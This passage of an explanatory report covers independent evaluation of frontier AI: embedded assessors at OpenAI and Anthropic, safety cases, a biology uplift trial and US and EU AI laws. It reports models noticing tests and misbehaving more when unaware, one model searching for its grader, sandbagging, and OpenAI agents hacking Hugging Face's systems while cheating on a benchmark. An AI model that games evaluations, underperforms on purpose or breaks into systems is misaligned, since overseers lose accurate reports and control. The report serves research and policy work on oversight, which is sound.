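METR also agreed to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A fourth organization, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Reporting mainly to them may be the quickest way to get a fault fixed, but it makes Goodfire more like a specialist contractor than a public watchdog.

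### More access, more redactions

METR's publications on Anthropic show how access and openness can conflict. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They based it on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

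Two weeks later METR published the first results from its closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could no longer veto the findings, but the report states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

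Anthropic had not necessarily become more secretive, since evaluators who see more confidential material have more to leave out. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters that readers can't examine it. They now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but it falls well short of the open disclosure that Friedler and colleagues wanted.

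METR used its freedom to publish a conclusion that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Publishing this doubt is good evidence of independence, at least for this one evaluator.

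### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI named its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and critics quickly compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem long before anyone put it in a report.

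Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he had a grievance, but he also knew how the company dealt with evaluators. Mother Jones was harsher, and disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI.

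The most convincing evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that accepted the terms. It wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". On that evidence, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise as he worded it by the end of November.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Ahmad, now its frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. After this first trial, Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. Its current agreement has some useful protections. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

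The rule about conversations could cause more trouble. Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, say that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it could also keep undocumented failures out of Apollo's reports. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline, and no document records this. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can tell readers that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not that the test was skipped.

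Even so, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. One danger the 2023 brief warned about was mistaking a report for a certificate of safety, which is much harder to do when the report lists what the evaluators couldn't check.

### Who chooses the evaluators?

OpenAI can approve or reject the individual Transluce staff who will work on site, on grounds such as security and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use this power to avoid its toughest critics.

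Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination, whereas METR came at Anthropic's invitation and was not sent by a regulator.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should be expert, have access to training and safeguards, be free to publish, and not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture, its first partner, doesn't fit the last requirement well, because the two companies already run a joint business group and Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is big enough to survive without the contract, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that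 embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. This avoids one conflict of interest, but Transluce must find money for salaries elsewhere. Public funding of the kind Philip suggested could cover them.

### Security, secrets, cost and speed

Developers have real reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says some information about its models would help people misuse them, and that details of training and computing power are trade secrets. It generally withholds a model's architecture (its design) from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. It described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

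This is hard to resolve because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model much more capable, a competitor would like to copy it and an evaluator needs to know about it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, identifies this as a main point of dispute in the negotiations. Anthropic's answer is three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it and publicly challenge redactions.

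Cost is a serious barrier for outsiders, few of whom can repeat an experiment that needs a developer's computers. It is a smaller obstacle for Anthropic, which, like Accenture, expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two companies present embedded evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing its development. An evaluator who needed an extra three months before each release would test that claim.

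These reasons are much weaker grounds for secrecy about harm to users. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the number of people who got wrong advice about a benefit. Privacy is a better reason for caution, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing totals.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

Under Transluce's published terms, no one outside Transluce and OpenAI has a part in choosing what to test. The tasks of OpenAI's other assessors also concern how models behave in training and inside the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Accenture will contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which may help a bank that buys a chatbot more than a customer whom the chatbot misleads.

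OpenAI's 2025 account also mentions a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being, which advise it on mental health. These advisers may understand users' problems well, but consulting them does not give users themselves a say in the decision.

A developer could answer that embedded evaluators look for dangers that can be found only in its own records, and that someone studying a welfare office should work in that office. This is largely right, since METR could spend a year at Anthropic without learning whether a welfare claimant received her benefits.

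A developer's conversation records could show whether the same mistake was reaching people through many different customers, which no single welfare office could discover. The evaluators at Anthropic would be well placed to check because they already have desks, company computers and confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic does not allow them access to customer data.

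## How have AI safety researchers responded?

METR and Apollo Research, two of the groups that have agreed to evaluate the big developers from the inside, do AI safety research. Researchers in this field mostly study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. They agree with Data & Society that no red-teaming exercise or benchmark can show on its own that a system is safe, though they seem to have reached that view largely independently. They disagree with Data & Society mainly about which dangers testers should look for first.

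### Agreement from separate starting points

Many safety researchers see testing as one of several lines of defense, an approach they call "defense in depth". The phrase appears in the title of *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with the executive director of the Center for AI Safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the approach to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes but together reduce infections substantially.

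This works well only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request has a 10% chance of getting past each of three safeguards. If the safeguards are independent, it gets past all three only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If the trick that beats one also beats the others, the request gets through 10% of the time, and a red team that tested each safeguard separately might never notice. Bengio and colleagues also think layered defenses may help less with society-wide effects, such as job losses, than with accidents and misuse.

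In March 2025, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, joined specialists from Microsoft and MITRE at CSET's public discussion *What's Next for AI Red-Teaming?* CSET's invitation described red-teaming as "far from a silver bullet", and Hobbhahn's own later statements about testing are at least as cautious.

The 2026 report has more authority than a panel discussion because more than 100 experts contributed to it and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisers. It repeats that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and it describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in real use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical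 advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Little of this is a reply to Data & Society. The report's passage on red-teaming draws on Feffer and colleagues, among others, but not on the institute. The link is more direct in an earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which lists the 2023 brief among its references. The citation shows that somebody found the brief useful, but it doesn't show whether the brief changed anyone's mind.

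The two communities also share some people. Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser to the 2026 report, although she and Lazar had called the field's technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). Blili-Hamelin, who helped write Data & Society's main texts on red-teaming, also co-wrote, with many others, a safety benchmark that the report cites. Several safety researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, joined Curtis, Iyer and colleagues in proposing their own program in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*.

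### A test shows the least a model can do

Safety researchers add that a test of ability gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, an argument that plays little part in Data & Society's work. A model that fails a dangerous task in a test might complete it with different instructions, better tools or more attempts. This problem is separate from that of untested cases, because it affects even the tasks that were tested.

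The number of attempts alone can make a big difference. Suppose a model breaks into a computer network in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report that the model can't break in. A criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), if the attempts are independent and he can tell when one has worked.

Giving a model better tools can also raise its evaluation results. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* noted that web search and specialized software can improve a model's ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A tester who gives the model neither will underestimate what a well-equipped user could do with it. Some models have also performed below their ability in evaluations, which researchers call "sandbagging".

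The minimum is reliable only if the success is real and doesn't come from memorized answers or a shortcut.

Lower-bound reasoning has affected what companies do. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

No test can completely rule out that a model could be made dangerous, so somebody has to decide how much effort is enough. A sensible standard would be to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would. OpenAI did something like this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, when it deliberately trained versions of them to be dangerous.

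For everyday harms, it is often better to measure a model's typical performance than its best. A welfare claimant needs to know how often a benefits chatbot is right when someone like her asks a question, not what an expert could get out of it after 50 attempts.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

Safety researchers have found signs that AI models may recognize tests and behave differently during them, which would make the results a poor guide to the models' normal behavior. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes note in it that the situation looks like a test.

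In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that Apollo first saw a model remark without prompting that it was being evaluated in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Apollo then worked with OpenAI on an experimental model partway through a large reinforcement learning run. The rate of such remarks rose from 2% in an early saved version to 20.6% in a later one. The later version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

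Apollo and OpenAI edited models' reasoning to find out whether remarks about being tested affect behavior. Covert misbehavior became more common when they removed the remarks and less common when they inserted such remarks into other reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model similarly mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn cautions that questions about cause and effect remain, and the editing didn't account for all of the behavior.

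The 20.6% comes from one experimental run, so it may not hold for other AI models. It also leaves out any tests the model recognized without writing so, and these can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 1% of the cases where it recognizes a test and 6% of the cases where it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the measured rate will be 5%, close to the 6% rate in real use. But if it recognizes another 60% without writing so, the measured rate will be 2%, and testers will think the model misbehaves a third as often as it does.

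More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. A model may misjudge today's date, so it can mistake a test with the correct date for a fake. One OpenAI model rejected Apollo's scenario about its successor because it expected a different name, and Apollo had to rewrite the setup. Developers could also train models not to mention tests, but Hobbhahn worries that this would hide their awareness of being tested without removing it. His warning is more credible because he was describing a weakness in the kind of tests his own organization makes.

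This problem gives safety researchers their own reason to want evidence from real use, where there is no test for a model to recognize. But they can't rely on it for every danger, because in the worst cases there would be no clear evidence until the disaster happened.

### What would a safety case add?

If no single test is enough, somebody has to put the results together. Many safety researchers want developers to do this in a safety case, which a developer would prepare before a major decision and an independent party would review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the document into four parts. For the city's benefits chatbot, they might look like this:

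- **Scope:** the chatbot, the records it can read and the office that will use it.
- **Objectives:** a definition of safe enough, such as "no more than 1% of claimants lose money because of wrong advice".
- **Arguments:** the chatbot is rarely wrong, and a claimant who gets bad advice can reach a caseworker who will correct it.
- **Evidence:** a benchmark for the chatbot's accuracy, a simulation for the route to a caseworker, and a small trial for the two together.

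Writing the argument down shows what each piece of evidence supports. If the city later closes its telephone line, half of the argument will no longer hold, but a reviewer who reads only the benchmark score will miss this because the score won't change.

Other industries already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the practice in the nuclear industry to 1965 and mentions later uses in healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers in these fields begin the safety case when they start developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. A document that a developer writes once, just before release, would not meet that standard.

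Safety cases meet some of the demands in Data & Society's 2023 brief better than others:

| What Friedler and colleagues asked for | What a safety case offers |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming alongside other methods | A structure in which each method supports a stated claim |
| Transparent access for outsiders | An independent reviewer, but not necessarily access for anyone else |
| An open statement of what the testing can't assess | A defined scope, though the developer may keep the document private |
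| Staff and plans for fixing problems | A document that someone must revise when the system changes, but no guarantee of money or staff |

The format gives claimants no say in the objectives. An official could choose the 1% limit without asking anyone who might fall within that 1%. The city could consult claimants, as the brief recommended, but the safety case would look just as complete if it didn't.

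*Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes a definition of a safety case that requires a given application in a given operating environment. This creates another difficulty for the developer of a general-purpose model, which has thousands of both. The developer could reasonably write a safety case about one danger, such as help with biological weapons, and leave a hospital or city to write its own about local use. But the hospital would need information about the model that the developer may not want to share.

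A safety case is also limited by the evidence available. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviors, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision about acceptable risk before release. If a model detects that it is being tested, a safety case based on those tests will be weak, however well the developer organizes it.

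### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Some safety researchers have begun to study people using AI as well as AI by itself. The 2024 interim report noted that no study had tested whether AI helped malicious users with practical laboratory work, as opposed to finding information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large randomized trial on part of that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One of the two senior authors was from METR.

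The study's 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

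Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference gives almost no evidence about which group was really better. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small for its main question because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

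Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

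The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, and some had outperformed experts. But in the laboratory they often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

This trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it doesn't show that current models are safe. The models tested are now more than a year old, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined group with more practice might do better, so the result is partly another lower bound. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

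The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorized publication. The researchers registered their main question in advance and kept control of the design, which limits how much a funder could have influenced the result. The time required is a bigger obstacle to more such studies. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, more than 22,000 laboratory hours in total, so no developer could repeat the trial for every new model.

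### Present harms or future catastrophes?

Data & Society has objected to safety researchers' priorities more than to their methods. In March 2024 it and 20 other organizations, including ARVA and the American Civil Liberties Union, signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024). Gina Raimondo was the US commerce secretary, and her department included NIST and its new AI Safety Institute. The signatories accepted that new kinds of risk deserve some attention, but said this should not take attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

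Their best argument is that evidence of present harms already exists. The letter cites reports of Medicare insurers using algorithms to cut off older patients' care, and of police arresting a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match. Investigators can interview the people harmed, find out what went wrong and check whether a remedy works. The letter calls methods developed this way "evergreen", because an agency that learns to measure and repair today's harms will be better prepared for new ones. NIST was also facing budget cuts, so spending on one kind of risk could easily leave less money for another.

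The claim about evergreen methods is partly right. Incident reports, outside access and the power to delay a release would help against both a biased hiring program and a model that assists terrorists. But many methods for common harms work by counting cases. An agency can count how often benefits are wrongly refused and see whether the number falls. It can't do the same with engineered pandemics, because the aim is to prevent even the first one.

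Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director and a co-author of the 2023 brief, made a more political argument in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He warned that politicians were using the word "safety" to bring together people with very different aims. He compared this to President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, Chen argued that the promise turned a demand to end racial violence into a program for modernizing the police. He feared that activists who wanted to challenge surveillance or the treatment of workers would similarly end up checking whether a company had completed its audits.

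This is a real danger, since a company can thoroughly test a system for monitoring warehouse workers without asking whether it should monitor them at all. But the argument also applies to Data & Society, because three weeks earlier Chen and his co-authors had recommended audits and impact assessments, which could become the same sort of routine. A history of how politicians have used the word "safety" also can't show whether a particular catastrophe is likely.

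Those who put catastrophic risks first have a strong argument that testing for irreversible harms has to come before release, even if the chance of harm is small. A city can find and repay the claimants harmed by a bad pilot program, but nobody can recall a virus. Preparation also takes time. Hobbhahn told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that the best time to start a big research program on scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers) is "immediately", because researchers who start too late may never catch up.

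Nobody knows how likely these disasters are. If one that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and it probably deserves more money than most present harms. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. The 2024 interim report found that some experts thought loss of control likely, some thought it implausible, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The experts had no agreed method for settling the question.

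Some of the evidence has changed since the letter. The interim report recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident was far from a catastrophe and doesn't show how likely one is, but part of the concern can no longer fairly be called "speculative".

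The signatories' worry about neglect has also gained some support. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable AI, and said that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, were looking at the broader ones. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if those bodies get comparable money and access. So far, the evaluators with the closest access to OpenAI and Anthropic are working mainly on catastrophic risks.

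## Do laws now ask for more than red-teaming and benchmarks?

Since 2023, lawmakers have required risk plans, incident reports and outside audits in addition to the testing that developers were already doing. Most of the rules for frontier developers concern a narrow set of catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Rules about AI's effects on ordinary people apply mainly to the organizations that use it, and one US state has recently weakened its rules.

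The four recommendations in the 2023 brief give a rough way to compare the main measures:

| Measure | Tools besides red-teaming | Outside access | Stated limits | Plans to repair harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, duties on developers (revoked) | Security reports | Government only | No | Developers reported their fixes |
| Rules for US agencies (2025) | Real-world tests, impact assessments, monitoring | A reviewer inside the agency | Partly | Human review and appeals |
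| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Other evaluations, incident reports | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, in a report to regulators | Fixes to the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risk plans, incident reports, yearly audits | One auditor, and a redacted report for the public | Partly | Plans for incidents, but no new right to sue |
| White House accord (2026) | Internal controls, audits | An auditor, but no promise to publish | No | A promise to fix problems |

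A match with the brief doesn't show that lawmakers had read it, because other specialists were giving similar advice.

### The federal order that put red-teaming into policy

Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developer. The definition was fairly broad, covering discriminatory output as well as security holes.

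The duty to report was narrower, applying only to companies building the most powerful models, roughly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies had to give the federal government their red-team results and describe what they had done in response. The public had no right to see the results, and a bad result did not automatically stop a release.

In December 2024, Gillespie and colleagues described red-teaming as "enshrined in AI policy and regulation". But on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on safe, secure, and trustworthy AI (PPC Land, 2026). The AGORA archive, which lists the order as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now labels it "defunct".

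### What federal agencies must still do

The rules for the government's own use of AI survived much better. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, compare the White House budget office's 2024 memo with its 2025 replacement. The new memo dropped the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" in favor of a single one, "high-impact AI", but kept most of the evaluation duties:

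- Before deployment, the agency tests the system in conditions that reflect the real world.
- It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data.
- Someone in the agency who is independent of the project reviews the assessment.
- After deployment, the agency keeps checking whether the system has changed or got worse.

The 2025 memo also directs agencies to offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Of the US measures in the table, this provision comes closest to what Friedler and colleagues recommended, because it covers what happens to people once a system is in use. Its weakness is that the agency chooses both the system and the reviewer.

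The memo also binds only federal agencies, so a city that buys a benefits chatbot has to protect itself. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company that offered a prominent law school a license forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency that accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system would break procurement rules, but a small city might sign it without noticing.

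### Europe's wider definition of risk

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, which is similar to red-teaming. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so in principle it covers much of what worries Data & Society's researchers.

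The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply, is more specific. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must also consider other risks, but has more discretion over them.

Companies that sign must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining under what foreseeable conditions their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This is a good version of the brief's third recommendation, except that the public may get only a summary. If the report reveals a serious problem, the European Commission can demand changes or order the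 developer to withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, public bodies will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. A program that decides who qualifies for benefits would fall under this rule, but a chatbot that only explains the benefits might not, even though its mistakes could cost a claimant just as much.

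### What will an auditor in Illinois check?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From January 2028, an auditor must examine each large developer every year. A large developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

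The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these companies to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

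The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, not whether its model is safe. Suppose a company's plan says it will run three tests of biological knowledge and delay any model that does too well on them. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests and delayed those models, but doesn't have to decide whether three tests were enough. The audit is still useful, because a company under pressure to release a model might otherwise skip its own safeguards without anyone outside finding out.

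The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the plan. Singh and colleagues wanted red teams to ask this kind of question about organizations. But the act doesn't define "internal controls", so much will depend on how demanding the auditors are.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with a summary. The company can remove trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies what it removes. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy.

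Penalties are low for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. A bad audit doesn't stop a release, though the publicity might do more damage than the fine.

The act does not give members of the public a right to sue. Lawmakers amended it to make this clear, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station. They also changed the audit rules to address concerns from several groups, including Anthropic, about auditors' qualifications and how confidential information would be protected. It makes sense to ask a developer whether an audit is practical, but the station mentions no group representing people harmed by AI systems.

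The act would therefore do nothing about most everyday failures. If a chatbot's mistake cost 50,000 benefit claimants $1,000 each, the total loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the damage threshold. Bad advice about benefits also isn't one of the listed kinds of incident.

### California, New York and the missing audit

California and New York also require large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar apart from the audit requirement. In California and New York, outsiders can read a company's plan, but no independent auditor has to check every year that the company follows it.

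Two California bills address who should check AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let state-approved private organizations certify AI systems, whose developers would then gain a defense against some lawsuits. This could encourage careful testing, but it comes close to the "seal of approval" that Friedler and colleagues warned against. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate might make it harder for that person to get compensation. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This could improve audits, but it wouldn't require anyone to have one.

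### Promises at the White House

The Trump administration has returned to reviewing models before release, but participation is voluntary. A June 2, 2026 order, mainly about cybersecurity, asks developers to give the government about a month's access to advanced models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

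On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
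2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is the most interesting because it gets bad news to people who could delay a product. The accord also gives some support to Friedler and colleagues' first recommendation, since it doesn't rely on a single kind of test. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common testing method or auditor. The four layers include no promise to publish the auditor's findings, and a company that breaks its commitments faces no legal penalty. The signatories did say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

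### Will the state rules last?

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, and Congress may limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of her version was not yet public. Illinois might have lost its audit requirement under the original wording, but would probably keep it under Trahan's version if the federal rules were weaker.

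Rules about everyday decisions can be vulnerable too. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required organizations that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and housing, to assess the risk of discrimination. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A rejected tenant who receives a notice learns that a program helped to judge her, but not whether it treats people like her unfairly.

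### Why do lawmakers prefer tests with a clear result?

Legislators have to write rules that officials can enforce. Officials can check whether a company published its audit within 30 days much more easily than they can determine whether its model harmed democracy. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also easy to apply, since a company can count operations before anyone has used the model. But the count indicates very little about who might get hurt, and a much smaller model could do a lot of damage in a welfare office.

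In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI evaluations appeal to policymakers because they look neutral and work across many settings. Officials and companies often talk about evaluations as if they were technical standards, like those for electrical plugs, but Abdu and Jacobs point out that a standard normally rests on agreement among experts in the field. A company can write an AI evaluation by itself and then use the score to sell its product, show that it is safe or argue against regulation.

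They worry that this moves decisions from specialists in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection to specialists in AI. Their evidence is mainly the language that companies and officials use to justify evaluations, which doesn't show whether the resulting rules work badly. The Illinois act fits their argument only partly. It names no benchmark and sets no passing score, but it lets each developer define the thresholds at which its own models become dangerous.

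Ho and colleagues think US law already offers a better model. Federal agencies have long had to measure whether their programs work, including programs that don't use AI. The same methods, including pilots, randomized trials and continuing quality checks, could show how an AI system affects the people it serves. The main obstacles are paying for this work and keeping the evaluators independent of the officials who bought the system.

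A state could require a staged trial of any benefits chatbot and make the city publish in advance which result would stop the rollout. Officials could enforce this as easily as a deadline for an audit report.
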